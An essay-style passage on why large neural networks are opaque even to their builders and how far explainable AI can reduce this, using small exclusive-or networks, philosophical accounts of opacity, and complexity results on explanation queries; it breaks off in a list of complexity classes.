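# Opacity from the internal complexity of neural networks, and how far explainable AI reduces it

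## What a neural network computes and why its builders cannot simply read it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts these numbers over many examples until the function's outputs come close to the right answers, rather than choosing them by hand. Such networks recognise objects in photographs and, as language models, write text by predicting one word after another.

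The people who build a neural network can look up every number in it and follow every step of its arithmetic, but if the network is large, they still cannot say in general why it produces the outputs it does. This condition can be called internal opacity. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls it "standard opacity" and stresses that it holds for experts as well as users. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that tries to reduce this opacity. Whether it can, and whether doing so reduces the network's performance, depends on what happens inside the network.

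### Neurons, layers and parameters

A neural network consists of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products and a number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function whose graph is not a straight line (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). Perhaps the most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The output is called the neuron's activation. For example, with weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, a bias of 0.5, and inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the total is 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is 0.87. If the total were −0.87, the activation would be 0.

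Neurons are arranged in layers. Each layer takes the activations of the layer before it, and the last one gives the output. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), explains that the layers in between are called "hidden" because the training examples show what the output layer should produce, but not what any hidden layer should. Nobody writes a specification for the hidden neurons, so the network's builders cannot look up what one of them is for.

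The weights and biases together are the network's parameters. Training sets them and they stay fixed in use, whereas the activations change with every input. The builders instead choose the architecture, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define as the number of neurons, their arrangement and the function each one applies to its total. An architecture defines a family of functions, one for every possible setting of the parameters, and training selects one of them.

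Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. One simple loss is the average of the squared errors. Training begins with small random weights. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates whether slightly increasing each parameter would raise or lower the loss, moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. Afterwards the builders try the network on a test set, examples that they kept out of training.

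### A network small enough to read

Goodfellow and colleagues work through a network for computing "exclusive or". The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the right answer is 1 when exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise.

A plain weighted sum cannot do this. When the first input is off, the output has to rise as the second goes from 0 to 1, and when the first is on, the output has to fall. But a weighted sum gives the second input one fixed weight, which cannot be positive and negative at once. The best it can manage is to output 0.5 in all four cases, for an average squared error of 0.25. Stacking up layers of plain sums is no help either, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The ReLU is what makes the difference. With two hidden neurons that use it, the following network gets every case right:

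f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

It has nine parameters. Each hidden neuron has two weights of 1 and a bias, which is 0 for one neuron and −1 for the other. The output neuron has weights of 1 and −2, a bias of 0, and no ReLU.

| x₁ | x₂ | ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
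| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

One hidden neuron counts the inputs that are on. The other fires, meaning its activation is above zero, only when both are on. The output is the count, with 2 subtracted when both inputs are on. Anyone who understands this knows why the network gives each output and what each parameter is for. Changing the bias of −1 to 0, for instance, would make the second neuron another counter, so the network would output the negative of the count.

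The same architecture allows a quite different solution:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

In g, one hidden neuron fires when only the first input is on, and the other fires when only the second is. No part of g counts the inputs. On the four training cases, g gives the same answers as f and has the same loss, zero. But when both inputs are 0.5, a case outside the training examples, f outputs 1 and g outputs 0. Correct outputs on the training examples therefore do not show which computation a network performs, even though that computation determines its outputs on other inputs. This is why so much of the literature on explanation is concerned with faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network really computes. For example, the explanation that g counts how many inputs are on would fit its outputs in all four training cases but would be false.

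Both f and g are unusually tidy because a person wrote them. According to Goodfellow and colleagues, gradient descent would usually not find "clean, easily understood, integer-valued solutions" even to this problem. It might find something like 2.5·ReLU(0.4x₁ + 0.4x₂) − 1.25·ReLU(1.6x₁ + 1.6x₂ − 1.6), which is f with its parts rescaled. With only nine parameters, a patient reader can still work out what this network computes.

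### From nine parameters to billions

Qwen3-32B is a language model with about 32 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect just like the nine above. Reading them at one per second would take about a thousand years and would not by itself explain how the model produces its answers.

A language model is hard to read partly because of its length, but also because its neurons are hard to name. The hidden neurons of f were easy to name because they took the two inputs directly, and everyone knows what those inputs mean. A neuron deep inside a language model takes in the activations of thousands of other neurons, whose meanings are also unknown. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* that individual neurons "may have no meaning to us from the outside", and that in most such models only the inputs and outputs have a plain meaning.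 Nobody can check every case either. There were four cases for f, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, and language models take far longer inputs.

It is still unsettled how much of a large model people can read. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) estimates that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated separately. If that is right, individual neurons are much easier to read than most of the field had believed. People would still need to work out how all the neurons combine to produce an output, which took only one line for f. The first non-trivial network that Cammarata feels able to "mostly understand" is an image model, not a language model.

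Two of the companies that build the most capable models have turned away from trying to read them completely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team used to be a full understanding of networks by breaking them down into parts, but that over the past year the team has moved towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from what they call ambitious reverse-engineering. These decisions suggest that a full reading is not close, but they don't show that it is impossible. Lindsey's reasons have a lot to do with urgency, because models already misbehave in ways that someone has to investigate now.

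### Two ways to explain a network, and the argument for them

Some explainable AI methods work on a finished network, and others intervene before the network exists. Post-hoc methods explain a trained network without changing it. Tull and colleagues give several examples, including saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that mattered most to the output, and Shapley values, which rank the inputs by importance. Their examples also include counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. For f with both inputs on, a counterfactual explanation would be that the output is 0 but would have been 1 if either input had been off. If the output were a refused loan, the applicant might find this useful, but the explanation is equally true of g and leaves out the hidden neurons. Other post-hoc methods do examine the inside of the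 network, as Cammarata's study of single neurons does.

An intrinsic method designs or trains the network so that people can read it directly. The textbook examples of readable models are linear models, which are weighted sums, and rule-based models such as decision trees, which apply a series of simple tests to the input. Neither kind is a neural network. Tull and colleagues relay an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that decisions on bail, loans or hiring should be made with readable models, because post-hoc explanations are often unreliable and because in many cases the readable model performs just as well. In language tasks, however, no weighted sum comes close to the performance of a large network, so intrinsic methods will matter there only if someone builds large networks that people can read.

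For a network that sorts things into categories, the natural measure of whether a readable model "performs as well" as an ordinary one is accuracy, the share of test examples it gets right. For language models, it is the loss when both are trained with the same amount of computation. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and at one quarter the loss would be 1.39. The amount of computation must be equal because more computation in training lowers the loss of almost any language model. A readable model that needs ten times the computation to match an ordinary one therefore performs worse by this measure.

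The claim that explainable AI can reduce internal opacity without loss of performance then rests on an argument with five premises:

1. Networks are opaque to experts because their inner computation is too complex to survey.
2. An account simpler than the network can be faithful enough to give understanding.
3. Post-hoc methods supply such accounts for real networks.
4. Networks built to be readable perform as well as others.
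5. People given either a post-hoc account or a readable network do understand the network better.

Therefore, explainable AI can reduce internal opacity without loss of performance.

The argument needs only premise (3) or premise (4) to hold, and the two carry different risks. A post-hoc method leaves the parameters unchanged, so it cannot reduce performance, and the only doubt is whether its explanation is faithful to what the network computes. If a network is built to be readable, people read the computation itself, so faithfulness is much less of a worry and the main doubt is about performance.

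The word "survey" in premise (1) comes from a definition by Durán and Formanek, quoted by Müller, on which a process is opaque to someone who "can't survey all of the steps of the justification". *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that "link uncertainty", rather than complexity, limits scientific understanding. Link uncertainty is roughly a shortage of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Her view seems right, but it concerns only what scientists can learn about the world by using a network. Doctors might learn a good deal about tumours from a well-tested network while its own workings stayed as obscure as before. Sullivan's view therefore gives some people less reason to mind internal opacity, but it doesn't dispute that complexity causes it.

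Premise (2) contains a tension, because an account as detailed as the network would be just as hard to survey. A useful account therefore has to leave things out, and whether it can still be faithful depends on what it omits. For example, "The output is 1 when exactly one input is on" is simpler than f and correct for all four cases, but it does not cover an input of 0.5.

Premise (5) is about people, and their sense of having understood is weak evidence for it. Researchers can instead measure simulatability, which is how well a person given the explanation can predict the network's outputs. For example, a person who has only the one-sentence account of f could only guess its output when both inputs are 0.5. Knowing what the two hidden neurons compute would let them work out that the output is 1, because the count is 1 and the other neuron stays at zero.

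## Internal opacity and the other kinds of opacity

Internal opacity is the inability of experts with full access to a trained network to say why, in general, it gives its outputs. Writers on AI also use "opacity" for trade secrets, tangled code, unpredictable training runs and databases that may reveal personal details. A method that reduces one of these problems may do nothing for the others, so saying that explainable AI reduces opacity means little without saying which kind.

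### What experts do not know about a published network

Much of the philosophical literature starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's 2009 article on computer simulations. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this definition to neural networks and makes the quoted phrase more precise. An element is, for example, one step in turning an input into an output. It is epistemically relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

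Opacity is then a relation between a system and a person. Zednik gives the example of a system that estimates the risk of a bank loan. A teller who types in an applicant's details only needs to know what the inputs and output stand for. An engineer who has to correct the system's mistakes needs to know what happens in between. The system can be clear for the teller's purposes while the engineer finds it opaque.

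Qwen3-32B, whose parameters are all public, is a good test of the definition. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) grants that neural networks are "fully transparent" in a mathematical sense, because anyone with the file can inspect every weight. If the parameters were the relevant elements, downloading Qwen3-32B would end its opacity, which it plainly does not. Zednik's reading avoids this result. Nobody can explain an output by citing a parameter whose role they don't know, and networks often represent abstract properties in ways that do not line up with single parameters. Experts who have every parameter therefore still lack the elements that would explain the output.

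Humphreys sometimes attributes opacity to computations running too fast for anyone to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a person can check it afterwards. Someone who had stepped through every line of a large program might still not know how the steps work together or how much each one contributed. Creel adds that tracing one path from input to output is not enough to understand a program, because an otherwise baffling program may have a single easy path, such as one that leads straight to an error message. The definition of internal opacity includes the words "in general" for the same reason. Experts who can explain one output of a network have learned something, but they may understand the network as a whole no better than before.

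Humphreys also defines a stronger notion, "essential" opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person cannot possibly know. Zednik points out that this impossibility is practical and depends on the person's time, money and computing power. For example, nobody can read a parameter every second for a thousand years, but a tool that extracted what matters in an afternoon would make the same knowledge possible. Explainable AI could therefore succeed even where opacity is essential.

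### Secrets, skills and what experts could find out

Suppose a bank gives loan applicants 10 points for each year in their current job, takes off 25 for each missed payment, and lends to anyone with at least 50 points. It keeps this rule secret. An applicant with eight years in the job and two missed payments gets 80 − 50 = 30 points and is refused without knowing why. The score is opaque to the applicant by Humphreys's definition, just as a huge neural network would be, but anyone at the bank could explain the refusal in a sentence.

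Müller calls this "shallow opacity", meaning that the institution in power could find the reasons if it wanted to. It is not internal opacity, because full access would end it. The applicant needs the bank to disclose the rule, and explainable AI would not help with that.

Jenna Burrell's well-known description of opacity, which Müller quotes, fits the applicant's position. She writes that people who receive an algorithm's decision rarely have "any concrete sense of how or why" it came about. Müller objects that this covers only a special case. In a passage that Creel quotes, Burrell also describes the harder problem, a mismatch between mathematical optimisation with very many variables and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". The training procedure does not favour numbers that people can make sense of.

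People can also have all the information but lack the skill to understand it, as when scientists borrow software from another field. Creel sets this case and secrecy aside to concentrate on opacity that affects skilled and knowledgeable people. Internal opacity is restricted to the same kind. A course in statistics might help a confused user of the bank's score, but the people who built Qwen3-32B already know statistics and the model is still opaque to them.

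One system can be opaque in several of these ways. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts have used to judge how likely offenders are to reoffend. Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, describes it as opaque both because its maker will not disclose the algorithm and because it relies on machine learning. If so, publishing the algorithm would end the secrecy but not the opacity that comes from machine learning.

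Müller calls internal opacity "standard opacity", meaning opacity that is not due to secrecy or lack of skill. His remarks conflict on whether experts can overcome it. He writes that opacity for experts also concerns "what they can know, even after research". Shortly afterwards, he describes systems that are opaque to both users and programmers, "but in a way that the expert analyst can overcome", and contrasts them with a kind of opacity that nobody can remove.

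Müller's two passages define standard opacity differently. On the first, explainable AI fails by definition, because any network that experts came to understand through research would turn out never to have had standard opacity. On the second, standard opacity is a problem that research might solve. The second reading is better, partly because it leaves the question to evidence and partly because Müller needs it to distinguish standard opacity from the irremovable kind.

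Müller calls the kind that cannot be removed "deep opacity". It is a different problem from internal opacity, because it concerns what someone might one day find out from a set of data. For example, a hospital spreadsheet that lists patients' nationalities and illnesses without their names looks anonymous until someone notices that only one patient came from Iceland. Nobody can guarantee that such data will stay anonymous, because that depends on future methods and on other datasets that someone may combine with it. Müller presents deep opacity as a threat to explainable AI as well as to privacy. The threat to privacy is real, but the spreadsheet contains no network to explain, and experts who fully understood a network would be no better able to say what else its training data might reveal.

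### The finished network, its training and its code

Internal opacity concerns a network that has finished training. Stein and Raidl study what they call learning opacity, which is a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and what results, such as why some training runs converge quickly and others never do. Full access does not remove this kind of opacity either. The builders have the learning algorithm, the training data and the code, but often still cannot predict the effect of a small change. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly altered a single training image. The network trained on the altered data gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

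They argue that this sort of sensitivity is built into how networks learn, and conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They suspect that looking for ways to reduce opacity other than building readable systems from the outset "might be a pipe dream".

This is too hasty if it is meant to cover internal opacity. A reader given a trained, rescaled version of the small exclusive-or network f can work out what it computes without knowing why training produced a weight of 0.4 rather than 0.5. Stein and Raidl are probably right that a better theory of training would help people understand finished networks, but people can make progress before such a theory exists.

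Learning opacity is broader than "training-opacity", a term that Stein and Raidl take from the philosopher Anders Søgaard. A network is training-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say how its parameters resulted from its training data. Søgaard calls a network "inference-opaque" if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it predicts a certain output from a certain input. Inference-opacity is the same as internal opacity. If a network refuses someone a loan, the applicant's missed payments might explain the inference, while explaining the training would mean identifying earlier borrowers whose records pushed the weights toward refusal. The two need separate treatment because a property of a network might cause one and not the other.

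Another philosopher, Florian Boge, distinguishes two dimensions of opacity: how a network learns and what it has learned. Stein and Raidl report that the how-dimension concerns how the function a network computes changes during training, which is close to learning opacity. The what-dimension concerns which patterns in the data the network uses, and it partly overlaps with internal opacity. For example, if physicists removed all information about a particle's mass from their data and a network's predictions became much less accurate, they could conclude that the network had relied on mass, but they still wouldn't know how its neurons used it.

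Networks in use also change. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term update opacity for cases where users cannot understand how or why an update has changed a system's reasoning or behaviour. In his example, a doctor enters the same information for two patients with the same symptoms and history, one before an update and one after it, and gets two different diagnoses. The doctor cannot simply trust the newer diagnosis, because retraining on new data sometimes makes a system less accurate. The doctor could not learn what had changed from an explanation of either version alone.

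A simple system can cause the same problem. If the bank raised its penalty for a missed payment from 25 points to 40 without announcing it, a returning applicant would be just as puzzled. So update opacity doesn't require internal opacity. Internal opacity does make it harder to fix, because experts who don't understand either version of a network are unlikely to be able to explain how the two differ.

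Creel separates transparency about the network from transparency about the software and hardware that run it. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm, the high-level rules that turn an input into an output. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and run transparency means knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

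The three kinds of transparency can fail separately. Scientists on a cosmology project found a structural problem when they implemented the same model in two standard software packages and discovered coding errors that the field had not known about. Balloon-borne telescopes face a run problem, because cosmic rays can flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. An engineer could rule out both kinds of fault in a neural network and still not know what the network had learned to do in training.

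Creel notes that a machine-learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that the learning produces. Engineers know the learning algorithm because people wrote it. Internal opacity is a lack of functional transparency about the algorithm it produces.

### The link between a model and the world

Someone can understand a network completely and still learn nothing from it about the world. Suppose a lender has records of only four borrowers and notes whether each one's house number is odd and whether their phone number is odd. All four combinations occur, and by coincidence the two who repaid their loans are the two with exactly one odd number. The exclusive-or network f fits these data perfectly and has no internal opacity, but nobody could learn from it why people repay loans.

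Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a neural network to the world, is the main thing that stops scientists from using such networks to understand the world.

A transparent model is not enough for understanding. The argument starts from a model that anyone can follow, Thomas Schelling's 1971 simulation of a neighbourhood with two kinds of coins on a board. A coin moves to the nearest free space if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated, even though the rule requires only 30% of neighbours to be alike. At first this showed only how segregation could arise. Some twenty years later, empirical work provided limited evidence that people's preferences about their neighbours are one of its actual causes. If researchers had found instead that institutional racism explained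 all segregation, Schelling's model would have been just as simple but would not have explained segregation in any real city.

Sullivan then argues that full transparency isn't necessary either. The explanation of segregation is the same whether a computer or a person moves the coins, and whichever coin moves when. Scientists who knew only a model's inputs and outputs could explain very little with it, but Sullivan thinks they know more than that about neural networks. They know how they trained and tested the network, and they can use saliency maps to see roughly which parts of an input mattered.

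The rest of the argument compares three networks that, according to Sullivan, are about equally opaque.

One network distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles in photographs, and its developers reported that it outperformed dermatologists. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is linked to cancer, so they can use the network to understand why a particular mole needs attention. That understanding is limited because most of the training photographs showed white skin.

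Another network, Deep Patient, learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people, and its developers tested it on 78 diseases. It predicted many of them better than earlier methods, but it had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The developers hypothesized that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence of the disease. This suggests that the network relied partly on doctors' decisions to order tests rather than on signs of disease. Deep Patient can point researchers to patterns worth investigating, but for now it cannot explain why people fall ill.

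The last network guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay person and a straight person, it could tell which was which in 91% of cases for men and 83% for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that traces sexual orientation to hormones before birth. However, many of the features the network tracked were grooming and poses for dating profiles, which have nothing to do with hormones. There is also considerable evidence against the theory from other research, so scientists can learn almost nothing from the network about the origins of sexual orientation.

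| Model | Can experts say why it gives its outputs? | Evidence linking it to the phenomenon |
|---|---|---|
| f, fitted to house and phone numbers | Yes | None |
| Schelling's board in 1971 | Yes | None yet |
| Melanoma network | Only roughly | Strong |
| Deep Patient | Only roughly | Partial |
| Sexual-orientation network | Only roughly | Very weak |

Sullivan concludes that something other than opacity accounts for the difference in understanding, since the three networks are equally opaque but provide different amounts of it. The comparison shows that the link matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because opacity doesn't vary across the three cases. Doctors might have learned more from a readable melanoma network, for instance exactly which visual patterns it used.

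Sullivan also considers the objection that the understanding comes entirely from the outside evidence. If clinical trials confirmed the patterns in Deep Patient, perhaps doctors would owe their understanding to the trials and could discard the network. She replies that a model still explains after scientists have established the link, as Schelling's does. This reply is more convincing for Schelling's model than for Deep Patient. The explanation in Schelling's model consists largely of the steps from mild preferences to a segregated city, which people can follow on the board, while nobody can follow the corresponding steps in Deep Patient. As a fallback, Sullivan argues that even if models are only temporary tools, scientists do not need to see inside them to learn about the world.

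Duede defends a similar conclusion by looking at how scientists use networks. He relies on the distinction in philosophy of science between the context of discovery, in which people come up with an idea, and the context of justification, in which they show that it is true. In his first case, mathematicians suspected that certain geometric properties of a knot were connected with its signature, a number that comes from an algebraic description of the knot. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric properties. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance, so a connection very probably existed. They then measured how sensitive the network's loss was to each property, and three stood out. The mathematicians used these three to form a conjecture, which they refined and eventually proved.

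The proof's validity doesn't depend on the network, so nobody has to understand the network to accept the theorem. The mathematicians did get a rough explanation of the network by finding which properties mattered most. But that explanation didn't have to be faithful, because a misleading hint would only have wasted some of their time. Duede agrees that opacity is a problem when people treat a network's output as a finding in its own right, such as a diagnosis, because they then need reasons to believe the output and opacity makes those reasons harder to find.

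### Purposes for which people still need to look inside

Some philosophers defend computational reliabilism, the view that a doctor may accept a system's diagnosis if the system is demonstrably reliable, whether or not anyone understands it. Hatherley replies that reliability is hard to determine. A system may do better than doctors across the whole population but worse among patients with a particular disease, and there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison to the other. The networks f and g also show that two systems with the same perfect record can disagree about a new case.

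Looking inside a model can also reveal that a link is weak. Medical researchers wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. The most accurate model they tried was a neural network. As Sullivan recounts, a readable, rule-based model trained on the same data gave asthma patients a very low risk of death. Their risk was low only because hospitals put them straight into intensive care, so sending them home could have killed them. The researchers inferred that the neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and they did not put the network into use.

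Sullivan treats this as a case of link uncertainty, since the data did not represent what would happen to patients at home. That is correct, but the researchers found the flaw by reading a simpler model. They could not read the neural network, so they had to guess that the two agreed.

Sullivan partly accepts this in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, distinguishing an external opacity problem, the missing link between model and world, from an internal one. To explain something with a neural network, scientists need claims such as "if this pattern had been absent, the network would not have classified the mole as a melanoma". They deliberately build such dependencies into many traditional models, but have to extract them from a neural network after training. The internal problem is to make sure that what they extract is faithful to how the network works.

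The two problems are connected, because researchers can hardly check whether the features a network relies on have a real connection with the phenomenon unless they know what those features are. For example, the sexual-orientation network's developers used saliency maps and found that it placed heavy weight on make-up and hairstyle. This finding about the network is also the best evidence that its success had little to do with the shape of people's faces.

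According to Sullivan, how much people need to understand a network's internal workings depends on inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim. Misunderstanding a network that reads handwritten digits does little harm. But people have long used claims that faces reveal character or sexuality to justify racism and persecution, so a network that seems to support such a claim calls for much stronger evidence about both the world and the network's workings.

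This weakens the earlier argument, which relied on saliency maps to show that neural networks are not complete black boxes. Sullivan now grants that most explanation methods, and perhaps all of them, can mislead, and that a saliency map can look the same for two different classes. She thinks current methods are good enough to explain some low-stakes phenomena. Where the stakes are high, their limitations can be a barrier, and researchers who have a choice should use a more reliable method even if it needs far more computing power.

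## Which properties of a network make it opaque

The argument for explainable AI starts from the premise that networks are opaque to experts because their inner computation is too complex to survey. "Complex" could mean several things. Anders Søgaard, who distinguished inference-opacity from training-opacity, lists five properties of neural networks that writers have blamed:

- Size: networks have very many parameters.
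- Continuity: they compute with continuous quantities rather than discrete symbols.
- Nonlinearity: they use functions such as ReLU, whose graphs are not straight lines.
- Instrumentality: their hidden neurons do not stand for anything that anyone specified in advance.
- Incrementality: training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, on small batches of examples that arrive in some order.

It matters in practice which of these properties causes opacity. For instance, engineers can build networks whose parameters take only two values, but this will not make the networks easier to understand if continuity doesn't cause opacity.

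### Adding one property at a time

To test whether a property makes networks opaque, Søgaard adds it in the most natural way to a model that people already find transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. If it does, the property is sufficient for opacity. He adds properties rather than removing them because, if opacity has more than one source, a network can stay opaque after losing one of them. He compares this to a book that is hard to read because of both its topic and its long sentences, which shortening the sentences won't make easy.

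He starts with small decision trees and Naive Bayes classifiers. One of his trees outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. This is exclusive-or again, with "red" and "box" as the two inputs. A Naive Bayes classifier treats each piece of evidence as independent of the others. Suppose half of all product reviews are positive, "great" is four times as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, and "broken" is twice as common in negative ones. Based on these two words, a review that contains both has odds of 4 × ½, or 2 to 1, of being positive.

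Søgaard argues that size alone is enough to make a model inference-opaque. He therefore considers a Naive Bayes classifier with a million parameters inference-opaque, although many engineers would call it transparent because a reader can go through the words one by one. A positive review of 50 words might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a review of 100 words might contain eight and four. "These eight words outweigh these four" is a crude but usable explanation, but as reviews get longer, the relevant words soon outnumber what anyone can hold in short-term memory. A decision tree with thousands of nested conditions would be too large to follow for the same reason. Size alone does not make a model training-opaque, however, because each parameter of even a huge Naive Bayes classifier is a frequency that someone could work out by counting examples.

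Neither continuity nor nonlinearity makes a model opaque by itself. Small naive Bayes classifiers are transparent even though they compute with probabilities, which are continuous, and small decision trees are transparent even though they are nonlinear. Søgaard also gives an example that chains two thresholds. If x is above 30, f(x) is 3x + 4, and otherwise it is x. If f(x) is above 15, g(x) is 4f(x) + 3, and otherwise it is x. A reader can work out that g(x) is x for x up to 15, 4x + 3 from there up to 30, and 12x + 19 above 30. A long chain of such steps would be hard to follow, but Søgaard attributes that difficulty to the chain's length.

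Instrumentality need not make a network opaque, although people do complain that hidden neurons have no inherent meaning. Scientists often invent intermediate quantities. Mass, for example, is the product of volume and density, and a small decision tree would be no harder to read if it tested an object's mass. One hidden neuron in the small exclusive-or network f is a similar quantity, since it counts the inputs that are on.

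Søgaard argues that incrementality doesn't affect inference-opacity, using the example of two identical networks. One got its parameters through training, while the other's were set at random and happened to match. Experts would find the two equally hard to understand. Incrementality does affect training-opacity, however. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if their values depend on the order in which thousands of examples arrived and nobody recorded that order.

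| Property added to a transparent model | Does it cause inference-opacity? | Does it cause training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless every order gives the same result |

### Whether size is enough without interactions

Søgaard rejects the idea that networks are opaque because they have all these properties at once, since some networks, such as those with two-valued parameters, lack one or more of them. He adds that online random forests, collections of decision trees that learn from a stream of examples, can be large, instrumental and incremental, yet small ones are transparent. He has found no small model that is inference-opaque, and offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that there are none.

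This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because a test that adds one property at a time cannot detect opacity that arises only when two properties are combined. If all small models are transparent, then opacity requires size, but size alone might not be enough. The only evidence that it is enough is the claim that enormous Naive Bayes classifiers and decision trees are opaque, and not everyone accepts that claim.

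Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, distinguishes three levels of access to a system. Every technical system is tractable, in that it carries out explicit computations. A system is intelligible if experts can inspect it piece by piece, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. A weighted sum of three inputs is fathomable, while one with a million inputs is still intelligible, and only the limits of human attention and memory keep it from being fathomable. According to Zerilli, deep networks are neither intelligible nor fathomable, because they are nonlinear as well as large, and nobody can disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. He concludes that their opacity differs in kind from that of a large linear model.

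Søgaard objects that linearity cannot be what separates intelligible models from unintelligible ones, because the decision tree for boxes and cylinders is nonlinear and anyone can understand it. Zerilli's own examples support this objection, since he counts random forests as intelligible and they aren't linear. Søgaard also points out that people can translate neural networks into decision trees. He thinks that if networks are unintelligible and trees are intelligible, only the size of the trees can explain the difference.

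Still, Zerilli's remark about interacting inputs seems right, even if linearity is the wrong way to capture it. Each input to a weighted sum has one fixed weight, so an expert can answer many questions about a sum with a million inputs by looking up one number. In f, however, the effect of x₂ depends on x₁. If an input's effect depended on 20 others, an expert might have to consider about a million combinations to say what that input does.

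The number of parameters is also a poor measure of opacity, because size makes a network opaque only if the parameters do different things. A network that adds up the outputs of a million copies of f, each with its own pair of inputs, has at least nine million parameters but repeats one simple rule. When every input is 0 or 1, it can be described completely as counting the pairs with exactly one input on.

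Trained language models are probably not this repetitive, since larger models need more neurons for each token (a word or part of a word). But parameter counts do overstate a network's complexity. Søgaard mentions methods that remove 19 of every 20 parameters with only a small drop in performance, although a network that started with a million would still have 50,000. The length of the shortest faithful description of the network would be a better measure, but nobody knows how to find that for a large network.

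### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Computational complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, use it to compare kinds of model. They treat one kind as more interpretable than another if a computer needs less work to answer certain questions about its outputs. All inputs and outputs are 0 or 1, and the main questions, which they call explainability queries, are these:

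- Smallest change: would flipping at most k inputs alter the output?
- Smallest sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k inputs whose current values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- Counting completions: given the values of some inputs, how many ways of filling in the rest produce an output of 1?

When both inputs are on, f outputs 0, and the smallest sufficient reason for this output consists of both inputs. Neither input's value guarantees the output alone, because turning the other input off would change it to 1. If the weight of −2 in f were changed to −1, the network would output 1 whenever at least one input is on, so when both are on, either would be a sufficient reason by itself.

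With two inputs there are only four sets to try. With 100 inputs there are about 10³⁰, and a set that leaves 50 inputs free has about 10¹⁵ completions to check. For some kinds of model a clever method avoids this search. Complexity theorists sort problems into classes according to how much work remains:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Researchers usually treat these as the feasible ones.
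- NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "yes". Smallest change is an example, because anyone who proposes some flips can run the network once to see whether they work. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Most researchers believe that no method solves them all in the time that P allows, but nobody has proved it.
- coNP is the counterpart of NP for "no" answers. Checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason belongs here, since a single counterexample proves that it isn't.
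- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems for which even checking a "yes" can mean solving a problem as hard as those in coNP. To find the smallest sufficient reason, a computer has to search for a set and also rule out every counterexample to it.
- #P contains problems of counting solutions, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are harder still.

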